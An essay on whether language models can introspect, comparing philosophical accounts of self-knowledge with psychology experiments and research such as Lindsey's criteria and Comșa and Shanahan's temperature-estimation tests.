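# Private and Externally Expressed Introspection in Language Models

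## What it means for self-knowledge to be private

Introspection is how a person forms beliefs about her own mental states. Philosophers have long disagreed about how it works and whether it differs in kind from the way people learn about one another's minds. In the last few years, researchers have begun asking the same questions about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which will generate descriptions of their own thoughts, motives and workings when asked. Some of these researchers hold that such a description counts as introspection only if the model reaches it by an internal route. Others also accept a description that the model reaches by reading its own words and inferring what lies behind them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the experimental evidence that models have special access to their own inner states as mixed.

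A person can learn that she is hungry in two ways. One woman sitting at her desk knows that she is hungry without looking at herself or at the clock. Another has not noticed any hunger, but she has just snapped at a colleague over nothing, remembers that she skipped breakfast, and concludes that she must be hungry. Both are right, but the colleague could have reached the second woman's conclusion from the same evidence if he had known about the breakfast. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) also uses hunger as an example, noting that other people can only infer it from a face, a remark or a physiological measurement, whereas the hungry person need not observe herself at all. The same is true of anger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) remarks that few people would say that someone who learns she is angry by seeing her face in a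 mirror has introspected.

People use "private" to mean at least four different things, so calling the first woman's knowledge private is ambiguous. Arguments about language models go wrong when they switch from one meaning to another.

### Four senses of "private"

The hungry woman at her desk used a method that works only on herself. Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, calls this "peculiar" access, because a method can be exclusively one's own and still be unreliable. She took a *private route*, which leads from the state to the belief about it without passing through outward behaviour. The route is still private if she then tells the whole office that she is starving, because telling them does not change how she came to know it.

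"Private" can mean three things here. The first is *privileged access*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* defines as being in a better position than anyone else to acquire knowledge of one's own mental states. This definition leaves open how one got into that position. In the second sense, a state is private if the person does and says nothing that would reveal it. In the third, which is much stronger and which some philosophers have meant, a state is private if no one else *could* know it, even in principle and with any instrument. Wittgenstein had this third sense in mind when he imagined a language whose words refer to what only its speaker can know, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains.

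Writers have often confused the advantage people have in knowing their own states with the private method by which they know them. In *Varieties of Privileged Access*, Alston (1971) complained that discussions of the subject had never paid enough attention to the differences. He found several distinct claims within the idea of superior knowledge alone: that one cannot be mistaken about one's own states, that no one can have grounds for doubting what one believes about them, and that no one else can show one to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) uses "privileged access" for both the special method and the special security, while noting that these are separate claims. Research on language models has the same confusion. Aoki and colleagues use the phrase for a way of knowing, and their "strict" version has two conditions: an observer with only the model's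 input and output text cannot reliably recover the quantity in question, and the model can, because its internal states encode it. It is clearer to use "privileged access" for the advantage and "private route" for the method, since each occurs without the other.

People have a private way of knowing their own moods, but it need not make them better judges of those moods than others are. A person can tell from the inside that she is anxious or depressed, but Byrne thinks her judgment about this is not especially reliable, and her friends may well be better judges. The bickering couple in a film who don't realize they are in love, though everyone else in the story can see it, are in an even worse position to judge.

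The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought people could know themselves better than others do without having a private route to that knowledge. He suggested that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of others at most in degree, and that the difference arises because each of us is always present to observe our own behaviour. A woman who heard every sharp remark she made this week has more evidence about her temper than a colleague who heard two of them, but she uses the same method as he does. If he had a recording of the whole week, most of her advantage would disappear. This matters for language models because an observer can usually have the complete transcript.

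In Byrne's example, a woman called Pam has a belief that is merely unexpressed. She cannot recall her new officemate's name, but she does believe that it is Andy, since otherwise nothing would explain how the name comes back to her on the train home. For the moment, nothing she does shows the belief, and she cannot report it. The belief is hidden from everyone, including Pam, so she has no working private route to it and no advantage over her officemate in detecting it. A good enough brain scan might still find it, so it is hidden in fact but not in principle.

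In-principle privacy is the hardest kind to isolate. McGinn, in *A Private World*, describes a cat with no introspective faculty. He argues that her sensations are private, but not because she knows them better than her owner does, since she doesn't know about them at all. If no conceivable instrument could detect one of these sensations, and it occasionally made her tail twitch in a way no one could tell from any other twitch, it would be private in principle even though the cat didn't know about it and her behavior, in a thin sense, expressed it. It is doubtful that anything is private in this way. McGinn allows that telepathy is at least logically possible. David Armstrong, who thought of introspection as a kind of internal scanning, held that one person's scanner could in principle be linked to another person's mind. If he was right, a private route to a mind is exclusive to one person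 only because of how people happen to be wired.

### How a language model produces a word

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass up through a stack of *layers*, and each layer revises the list for every token, drawing on the lists for the tokens before it. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's *activations*. From the final list for the last token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*.

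After the forward pass produces its scores, the software picks a token in a separate step called *sampling*, in which it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is: if a token has score z and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens' scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and a little less than twice as likely at 1.5. Text therefore becomes less predictable and more likely to wander as the temperature rises.

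The software then adds the sampled token to the end of the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text. So the model's own output becomes its input, in the same stream as the user's words, and the loop continues until the answer is complete. (Models also keep some intermediate results from earlier tokens for reuse, which makes the line between inside and outside less clean than it looks here.)

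### State, text and report

An *internal state* is a condition of the system itself, such as a pattern of activations. A *self-report* is a statement the system produces about its own states, workings or dispositions. The *visible text* is the prompt and every token the model has produced so far, all of which an observer could also read.

A language model's internal state can lead to a self-report by two routes. The private route is a causal path from the state to the report that does not pass through the model's sampled tokens. On the other route, the state affects the visible text, which then affects the report. A report produced this way is an *output-mediated self-report*. The woman who inferred her hunger from her temper took this second route, relying on behavior that her colleague could also observe.

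*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how a model could learn about its internal state by reading its own output. Suppose researchers alter a model's activations so that it keeps returning to one concept. After a few sentences, the model may correctly say that it is obsessed with that concept, but any user could conclude the same from the text. If the model instead names the concept in its first few words, before anything in the text reveals it, then, barring a lucky guess, the information must have come directly from its internal state. Lindsey counts only the second case as introspective.

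Temperature is an even clearer example because the model has no direct internal access to it. The setting changes the scores after the last layer has computed them, so the activations that produced those scores contain no information about it. The setting instead affects which tokens are sampled. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate whether its temperature was high or low. With the setting at 0.5, the model cited the consistency of its recent responses and correctly concluded that the temperature was relatively low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal form of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that their definition is too lenient and that real introspection requires privileged access. Both sides accept that the information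 went through the text, but they disagree about whether that rules out introspection.

In practice the two paths are hard to separate. A model samples a self-report one token at a time, so the words already written are part of the visible text and can shape the rest. An opening "yes" might depend directly on an internal state, while the explanation after it only elaborates on the "yes". The same difficulty arises when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, with more visible text that can shape the answer.

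The diagram also shows how the senses of "private" differ for a machine. A private route is the upper arrow. Privileged access means that the model does better than an observer at the text box, and it could succeed or fail at this whichever arrow it relies on. An unexpressed state has no downward arrow. In-principle privacy would mean that no one could ever open the left-hand box, which is false for language models because whoever runs the model can record its activations. Lindsey concedes that it is quite difficult to pin down what a given pattern of activations means to a model, but this is an obstacle of interpretation, and nobody has to *be* the model to overcome it.

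### Why fluent self-reports settle nothing

Asking a language model about its internal states is not enough to establish that it has self-knowledge, because its training data includes many people's descriptions of what goes on in their heads. A model can learn from these what an introspective report sounds like, just as it learns what a recipe sounds like.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model wrote six lines of verse, then listed six steps from brainstorming to revision, the last of which included reading the poem aloud several times. A human poet might well have done all six, but the model had no means of reading aloud. On a charitable reading, parts of the account could still be accurate. For example, the reported choice of a simple rhyme scheme might correspond to the influence of the rhyme in the opening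 lines on the later ones. Comșa and Shanahan allow for this but still conclude that the model was imitating human self-reports, because imitation explains the output far better than any causal link between the model's internal states and the content of its report.

A *confabulation* is a plausible self-report that was not caused by the state it describes. People confabulate too. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed people four identical pairs of stockings and asked which was of the highest quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one gave position as a reason, and those who were asked whether it had influenced them said it had not. They need not have been lying. In this and similar studies, Nisbett and his colleagues found that people's explanations of their own behaviour closely matched the guesses of outside observers,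 which suggests that both groups relied on the same common-sense ideas about why people do things.

A confabulation can be true, which makes it hard to detect. Lindsey points out that a model might correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard design) merely because its developers trained it to produce that sentence. Such a report lacks *grounding*, which requires that the report would have been different if the state it describes had been different. Denials are no more informative. When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, most of the replies were wrong, and a typical one denied that the model had any such setting. Silence doesn't show much either, since a person who can neither speak nor write can presumably still introspect.

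A model that can imitate introspective reports may also introspect, but a transcript will look much the same either way. Investigators therefore need more than conversation. For example, they can alter the model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. They can also make the model repeat one fixed sentence so that its wording reveals nothing, as Aoki and colleagues did when testing whether models can control their own activations.

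## The view that introspection must not pass through output

### The mind as its own monitor

The idea that introspection needs an internal route is much older than language models. In 1689 John Locke wrote that people have a faculty for perceiving the workings of their own minds, and that it is enough like the senses to be called "internal Sense", although it has nothing to do with external objects. Philosophers call such views *inner-sense* theories. David Armstrong gave a well-known modern version in 1968, describing introspection as a scanning process in the brain that takes mental states as input and produces representations of them as output. On this view, a pain is a separate state from the awareness it causes. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Armstrong thought the scanning was quick, simple and more or less continuous, so it happens whether or not anyone tries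 to introspect.

William Lycan also thinks that conscious experience requires the mind to monitor itself. He concedes that the comparison between introspection and the senses is imperfect, because seeing something red has a distinctive quality, but introspecting the seeing adds no further quality. Inner-sense theorists can accept this because they need only the causal structure from the comparison, in which a mechanism responds to a state and produces a belief.

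Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple mechanism of this kind in 2003. They picture a person's beliefs as sentences in one box and her desires as sentences in another. Suppose a woman wants her father to fly to Hong Kong on Sunday. The mechanism copies the sentence about her father from the desire box, puts "I desire that" in front of it, and places the result in the belief box. She now believes that she has this desire, without having to say anything, do anything or observe herself.

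Nichols and Stich also offer evidence that people have such a mechanism in addition to their general ability to reason about minds. They argue that autistic people do badly on tests of this ability but can describe their own mental states in autobiographies. They also argue that people with schizophrenia reason well about minds but sometimes fail to recognise their own actions or struggle to report their own thoughts. If each ability can fail without the other, they are probably separate. This evidence is contentious, and the autobiographies in particular are weak support for an internal route, because their writers have had years to observe their own behaviour.

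A better argument comes from what opponents of this view concede. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who thinks that we learn about our own minds mostly by applying a theory, as we do with other people's, still allows that a person can draw some conclusions about her own state while perfectly still and silent. Gilbert Ryle, who emphasised behaviour, admitted that people have "silent soliloquies" which an observer of their behaviour apparently could not detect. According to the encyclopedia, a complete parity between self-knowledge and knowledge of others is probably impossible to sustain. So people very likely have a private route to some of their states, but it doesn't follow that only this route counts as introspection.

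Defenders of this view usually appeal to immediacy. Suppose you see a car and infer that you are having a visual experience of a car. You have learned something true about your current mental state, but many philosophers would not call this introspection, because you inferred it from a fact about the outside world. For the same reason, learning that you are angry by looking in a mirror doesn't seem to be introspection.

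Inner-sense theorists can claim that introspection is immediate in only one of two senses. The entry on self-knowledge in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of someone who knows that it rained last night because the pavement is wet. Her knowledge is indirect because it relies on her awareness of something else, the pavement, and also because several causal steps lie between the rain and her awareness of it. Armstrong's scanner involves causal steps too, and scanning can go wrong at any of them. But a person doesn't *infer* her pain from the scanner's activity, just as she doesn't infer that a car is in front of her from the activity of her optic nerve. In a language model, any path from a state to a report runs through a great deal of arithmetic, but a long internal path doesn't rule out immediacy in the sense that inner-sense theorists need.

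### Could a rational person be self-blind?

The most influential objection to inner-sense theories comes from *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II* (Shoemaker, 2010), which dates from 1994. Sydney Shoemaker rejects the Cartesian idea that nobody could be in a mental state without knowing it. But he also rejects what he calls the broad perceptual model, on which mental states exist independently of their owner's awareness of them, as trees exist whether or not anyone sees them.

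Shoemaker argues that if the broad perceptual model were right, a person could be *self-blind*. She would have mental states of some type and understand what such states are, but have no introspective access to her own. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004) points out that this definition allows her to find out about her states in other ways, for example by observing her own behaviour. She would always have to rely on such methods, as the woman did when she worked out from her bad temper that she was hungry. The seminar notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise the argument: introspection can resemble perception only if self-blindness is conceivable, it is not conceivable, and therefore the inner-sense model is false.

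Shoemaker's argument depends on the claim that self-blindness is inconceivable. He defends it by imagining George, a rational man who has the concept of belief but is self-blind to his own beliefs. George will see that something is wrong with saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though the sentence could be true. (This is Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore.) Being rational, he will avoid such sentences. He will also see that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it is raining?" as to "Is it raining?", so he can answer both by looking out of the window. As MIT OpenCourseWare summarises the argument, if the story continues in this way, plausibly nothing George says or does will ever reveal his self-blindness. But then nobody could be sure that self-blindness isn't the normal human condition, so Shoemaker thinks it better to conclude that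 someone like George is impossible.

Shoemaker has similar arguments about other states. Someone self-blind to pain might have pains that were unpleasant without his minding them, which Shoemaker sums up as "His pains hurt, but they don't hurt him." And someone self-blind to his beliefs could not be fully rational, because rationally removing a contradiction from one's beliefs requires knowing what they are. An obvious reply to the argument about contradictions is that they could be removed automatically, without the person knowing about it.

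Defenders of inner sense can answer the argument about George in several ways. The Notre Dame guide discusses a similar story, about an agent who works out when it is useful to say "I believe that". It concludes that the story does not obviously expose any absurdity, because the agent may still be self-blind. Similarly, George's self-blindness could be possible even though it would be undetectable from his behaviour. Kind (2003) argues in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. Even if every rational creature had to know its own beliefs, it could still know them through inner sense.

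The guide also questions Shoemaker's restriction to people who have the relevant concepts. Necessarily, any human who is short-lived by our standards lives for less than 120 years. We learn nothing from this about what it is to be human, because it follows from what we mean by "short-lived". Similarly, if everyone who has the concept of belief must have access to her own beliefs, this may be a fact about what it takes to have the concept rather than about beliefs. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, is willing to grant that self-blindness is impossible, but argues that the best explanation still treats a person's states and her beliefs about them as wholly distinct. Kimble (2013), in *Inner Sense and the Broad Perceptual Model*, likewise holds that the perceptual model can survive Shoemaker's objections.

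These replies seem good enough to keep inner-sense theory viable. But even if they all fail, Shoemaker's argument does not support the view that reading one's own output is introspection. He objects that inner-sense theorists put too much distance between a state and its owner's knowledge of it. On his own account, the brain state that realises someone's belief that it is raining may also be the core of her belief that she believes it. That link is closer than the one Armstrong's scanner provides, and it doesn't pass through anything she says or does.

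A language model can report whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France by answering whether Paris is the capital, and its self-report will usually fit the rest of its behaviour. If Shoemaker is right that George's behaviour would never reveal his lack of introspection, then such self-reports are no evidence that anything inside the model monitors its states.

### Lindsey's four criteria

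Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a model demonstrates *introspective awareness* if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

*Accuracy* means that the description must be true. Models fail this quite often. They sometimes claim to know things they don't, or deny knowing things they do, and they can be wrong about how they do calculations.

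*Grounding* means, as before, that the description must depend on the state it describes. This rules out the model that calls itself a transformer only because of its training, and it also rules out a lucky guess from the prompt. Suppose a user pastes in a long story about a funeral and asks the model what is on its mind, and the model replies "grief". Concepts connected with grief may well be active inside it. But if the model would still reply "grief" with that activity suppressed, because that is the obvious thing to say after such a story, then the report is true but not grounded. The model is then roughly like the person who infers her visual experience from the position of the car.

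The *internality* criterion, which distinguishes this view, requires a private route from a state to the model's description of it. Lindsey's example involves a *jailbreak*, a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do things it was trained to refuse. A model may infer that it has been jailbroken because its earlier replies in the conversation were odd. This conclusion is accurate, and it may well be grounded too, since a model in its normal state would have given normal replies and found nothing odd in them. It fails to count as introspection on this view only because the model reached it through the transcript.

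Lindsey calls this ability "pseudo-introspective" and says it lacks the "private" quality that people typically associate with genuine introspection. A user who reads the same odd replies can draw the same conclusion, because the model's inference does not depend on the transcript being its own.

Even so, he thinks the ability is important and useful in practice. If a model notices halfway through a conversation that it has been giving out instructions it would normally withhold, it can stop, however it found out. The user can also check the model's reasoning against the text, which she cannot do with a report of something internal. The drawback of reading output is that the model must produce the odd replies before it can learn anything from them, whereas an internal route could in principle reveal the problem before the model writes anything.

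The last criterion deals with cases that are internal but still seem too shallow. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating some of its artificial neurons to push it towards the word "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer, and the push determines the next word. "I am thinking about love" is accurate, it depends on the stimulated state, and it doesn't depend on the model's having read anything revealing in its own output. But Lindsey doesn't count it, because the model doesn't recognize its own state until it completes the sentence.

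He therefore requires a *metacognitive representation*, meaning that the model must internally register a fact about its own state before or while it produces the report. In the "love" case, this would have to be something like a representation of *a thought about love*, rather than just an impulse to say "love". Nichols and Stich's mechanism puts "I desire that" in front of a sentence because the sentence came out of the desire box, so the opening words carry information about the person's state. The model in the "love" case, by contrast, would have begun with "I am thinking about" regardless of its internal state.

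Lindsey admits that he doesn't show such representations directly. Instead he asks questions that an impulse alone is unlikely to answer. If researchers ask the model whether it notices any unexpected thoughts, a push towards the word "love" is not a push towards the word "yes". A model that says "yes" when they stimulate it, and "no" when they don't, must apparently have registered something about its state, though perhaps only that the state was unusual. (Whether that amounts to knowing one's own state is a further dispute.)

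Lindsey's criteria don't require a scanner like Armstrong's. They don't specify a mechanism, and they allow a model to have introspective awareness of only some parts of its state, and only in certain contexts. He says the most prosaic explanation of his own experimental results is a collection of separate circuits, each with one narrow job.

### Is internality a definition or a test?

Lindsey presents his criteria as conditions for a *response* to *demonstrate* introspective awareness. This leaves open whether internality is part of what introspection is, or only part of what it takes to show that introspection has happened. His wording supports both readings. He says that the influence of the state must not go through the model's sampled outputs. He also says that a response does not demonstrate introspective awareness if someone could infer the description from the model's earlier outputs.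 The first condition concerns the path the information took and the second concerns what an investigator can conclude, so a response could meet one and fail the other.

Suppose a model writes three paragraphs about the sea and then reports that it is thinking about the sea. Suppose also that the report came straight from its activations and would have been the same if the paragraphs had been about something else. Even so, an investigator who had only the transcript would have no reason to credit the model with introspection, because anyone could have inferred the report from the paragraphs. Internality works here as a rule of evidence, so a report that fails it may still be introspective.

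Suppose researchers had a complete and intelligible record of everything that happened inside the jailbroken model, and it showed that the model worked out its condition purely by reading its earlier replies. Everyone would then know which path the information took, so if internality were only a rule of evidence, it would no longer give anyone a reason to withhold the word "introspection". Yet Lindsey would presumably still withhold it, because he objects that such cases lack a quality that genuine introspection has. Similarly, if people hesitate to say that the woman who sees her angry face in the mirror is introspecting, it is not because they doubt how she learned of her anger.

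So the strict view does contain a claim about what introspection is, and Lindsey seems to accept it. But his criteria, as worded, can't be the whole definition, because they apply to a system's description of its state, and he allows that introspection may happen without any report. Some animals may introspect, for example, as people without speech or writing presumably do. A model could in principle introspect without showing it in its responses, and Lindsey suggests that better tools for reading activations might one day find unspoken representations of this kind. A definition that covered these cases would have to say roughly that the system represents its own state, and that the state's influence on that representation does not pass through the system's output. This is close to what Armstrong said about people.

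There is some reason to take seriously the possibility that language models introspect silently. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* is doubtful that models can introspect, but it also argues that if a model could, we shouldn't expect to see this in its text. Models learn mostly by predicting what other people wrote, and in that text "I" almost never refers to the model. The model's own states are hardly relevant to predicting what a stranger will say he notices when he introspects. A model that fails to demonstrate introspective awareness may therefore still have some. The same argument weakens the evidence from apparent successes, since a first-person sentence need not be about the model that produced it.

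An internal path may also not be enough for introspection. The same post describes a hypothetical person with "introspective blindsight", who can reliably guess the answers to questions about her own mind without any feeling of looking inward. Even if her guesses are accurate, grounded and internal, it is unclear whether she is introspecting.

Whether the internal path is necessary depends on how much weight one gives to immediacy. Lindsey quotes a definition by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish that requires only that a system represent its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its ongoing behaviour. A system that got this information by reading its own words could meet that definition, and Comșa and Shanahan's is similarly permissive. Lindsey counts a success only if the model detects a planted concept before mentioning it, so his experiments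 can show which route a report took, but not that the other route isn't introspection. To support that claim, defenders of the strict view have to rely on cases like the mirror. The mirror is an easy case because a face is plainly not part of the mind, whereas it is less clear that a model's own words are not part of its thinking.

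## The view that self-knowledge can come from one's own words and behaviour

### Finding out about oneself from the outside

On a rival view, the woman who learns from a mirror that she is angry has done nothing unusual. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued that we find out about ourselves in much the same way as we find out about others, by noticing what we say and do. Someone who wonders whether she is vain has to notice how often she brings up her own successes and how she reacts when a friend wins a prize. She can't find out by looking inward because, for Ryle, words like "vain" stand for tendencies to behave in certain ways rather than for hidden events.

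Ryle also thought that philosophers had misdescribed introspection. If noticing a mental act took a second act of inner attention, then noticing the second would take a third, and the series would have to stop somewhere. He also thought that some states can't be observed calmly without ending them, as with panic. In his view, people mostly rely on ordinary memory, and can remember their feelings just as they remember their words. The argument about the series shows at most that some mental acts go unnoticed, which Armstrong could accept.

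Ryle's view of self-knowledge doesn't depend on the behaviourism that philosophers usually attribute to him and have long rejected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes. Even if anger is an inner state that causes sharp remarks, an angry person could still find out about the anger from the remarks.

The psychologist Daryl Bem turned this idea into an empirical theory in 1965. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, it has two postulates. The first is that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their behaviour and its circumstances. The second is that, to the extent that their internal cues are weak or ambiguous, they are in the same position as an outside observer. The theory therefore leaves room for states that people recognise without behavioural evidence, such as a bad toothache, as well as attitudes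 they may have to infer, such as whether they like jazz, from how often they play it.

Bem's best-known argument reinterprets an experiment in which people did a dull task and were then paid either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those who got one dollar later rated the task more highly than those who got twenty. The usual explanation was *cognitive dissonance*, meaning that they felt uncomfortable about misleading someone for so little and relieved the discomfort by changing their minds about the task. Bem explained the result without any discomfort, by proposing that the participants judged their own attitudes as they would have judged someone else's. Someone who praises a task for twenty dollars is probably doing it for the money, but someone who praises it for one dollar probably means it. When Bem described the experiment to outsiders, their guesses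 about the participants' attitudes followed the same pattern.

This match between participants and outsiders is less impressive than it sounds, because observers don't all draw the same conclusion. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) held that observers who focus on the person attribute the behaviour to his own motives, while those who focus on the situation attribute it to outside incentives.

Another experiment only partly fits Bem's theory. People who were afraid of snakes watched slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up for slides that announced an electric shock, but not for pictures of snakes. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not heartbeats. They behaved as if they had inferred that they weren't so frightened of snakes, but their answers gave no sign of this when the experimenters asked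 them directly.

### Children, and the silent thinker

Gopnik (1993), in *How We Know Our Minds*, defends a similar view with evidence from children. Suppose a three-year-old sees a sweet box, says there are sweets in it, and then finds that it contains pencils. If asked what she thought was in the box before she opened it, she will often say "pencils". She will often give the same wrong answer about what a friend who hasn't looked inside will think. Children get better at both questions at about age four. If the child had a private route to her own beliefs, the question about herself should have been much easier than the one about her friend.

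Gopnik accepts that adults feel as if they know their own minds directly, and she compares this to expertise. A strong chess player sees at once that a position is lost, and is unaware of any inference, but only because the player has made such inferences thousands of times.

An obvious reply is that the child has to report a belief she gave up a few seconds ago. Private access to her present states would not help if she had already replaced the old belief and kept no record of it. So the errors are evidence that children remember past beliefs poorly, and only indirect evidence against introspection of current ones. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich, who favour an internal mechanism, also criticise theories like Gopnik's, relying largely on contested evidence about autism and schizophrenia.

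A person lying still in the dark can realise that she has decided to leave her job, although she has done nothing from which to infer it. Peter Carruthers has the most developed answer to this problem. He holds that we know our own attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and decisions, by using the same abilities we use to read other people's minds. *How We Know Our Own Minds* (Carruthers, 2009) compares this account with three others, all of which accept that we can introspect our attitudes. On Carruthers's account, we interpret our inner speech, mental images and feelings as well as our outward behaviour. In the dark, the person thinks the sentence "That's it, I'm handing in my notice" and quickly interprets it as a decision, without noticing that she is interpreting. She could be wrong, since the same sentence might only express a bad mood.

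When a beeper interrupts people at random moments, some report that they were having a thought without words or images. Such thoughts are a possible counterexample. Carruthers can reply that people produce these reports by quickly interpreting what they were doing at the time. This reply may be suspect because it is hard to refute.

Carruthers's view partly agrees with the inner-sense view. He accepts that people have direct access to their inner speech and images, but not to the attitudes behind them. So the woman in the dark infers her conclusion from evidence that nobody else has, whereas Ryle's observer could in principle have had the same evidence as the person he was observing. How much Carruthers's account helps with language models depends on whether their tokens are more like inner speech or talking aloud.

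### How people explain their own choices

Psychologists have a large body of evidence that people often interpret themselves when they think they are introspecting. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known collection of this evidence and includes the stockings experiment. That experiment had only 52 participants, and Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

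In a more carefully designed experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had seen that pair were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third agreed that the words might have had an effect, but for some target words, far more students claimed an influence than the pairs could have influenced.

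In one experiment, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's explanations of their own judgments with outsiders' guesses. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of these five factors had affected each rating. Observers who had not read any file answered general questions, such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

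The results are correlations, where 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .14 | .84 |
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers described the influences on their intelligence ratings very accurately, but the observers' guesses were slightly better, correlating .98 with the actual effects. It is common knowledge that a good academic record makes someone seem intelligent. For the other ratings, the readers' explanations were almost unrelated to the actual effects but still close to the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had applied the same common-sense theories, and proposed that a correct report should count as awareness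 only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

This conclusion has several problems. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor, and with so few points a figure like .11 is compatible with a good deal of insight. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, criticised the statistical tests as inappropriate, reanalysed the same data and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, argued that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected, and that the comparison with observers was confounded. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves allowed that shoppers might deny the effect of position to avoid looking silly. It is also risky to infer that people used the same method because they gave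 the same answers, since two people may both say that it is raining when one has looked out of the window and the other has read the forecast.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the more basic objection that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the stockings and settled on the last pair, even if she doesn't know why that pair seemed best. Nisbett and Wilson come close to granting this. They say that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and know more about their own emotions and plans than observers do, so the scepticism of Nisbett and Wilson concerns how one mental event leads to another.

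Later experiments are harder to dismiss in this way, because people seem to lose track of the choice itself. Johansson and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter even counting suspicions they voiced later. When they missed a swap, an effect called *choice blindness*, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

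Choice blindness fits Bem's theory. The participant takes the photograph in her hand as evidence of what she chose, and works out her reasons from that. But choice blindness may only show that people have poor memories for faces they glanced at. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the procedure, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participant to describe how she had made the choice. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps, so the failure isn't inevitable. The interview may have given them access to the decision or just helped them remember the right face.

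The human evidence gives good reason to think that people often rely on interpretation without realising it. But in most of these experiments interpretation led people to the wrong answer, so the evidence doesn't show that it is a good source of self-knowledge. The students who explained why they had said "Tide" were applying a general theory of why people name detergents rather than interpreting their own behaviour, and would have given much the same explanation whatever had happened in their heads.

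### Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition

Comșa and Shanahan apply this tradition to language models. Their epigraph, which they attribute to E. M. Forster, is "How do I know what I think until I see what I say?" They count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model through a causal process that links the state or mechanism to the report. They call this "lightweight" because it doesn't require immediate or privileged access. They take no position on which account of human introspection is right, and don't rule out that models also have more direct mechanisms.

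Of Lindsey's criteria, this view keeps accuracy and something close to grounding, but drops internality and metacognitive representation. It would still exclude the students' explanations of "Tide", even if some happened to be true, because they came from the students' common-sense theories rather than from the actual cause of the answer.

Gemini's account of writing its elephant poem fails for the same reason, since it is best explained as an imitation of how people describe their writing. Comșa and Shanahan judge the account as a whole, but one part of it is harder to classify. The account includes the claim that the model chose a simple rhyme scheme. Whatever process inside the model produced the rhymes also put them into the poem, which the model could then process as input when generating its report. If the claim came about in this way, it may have the kind of causal history that the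 definition requires, unlike the claim to have read the poem aloud. The definition therefore works better when applied to individual claims than to whole reports.

They chose temperature for their other case because a correct answer is unlikely to come from imitation. People have no sampling temperature, so there are no human reports of one to copy. The user sets it for each conversation, so the model can't have learned the current value in training, and its developers didn't train it to detect the value.

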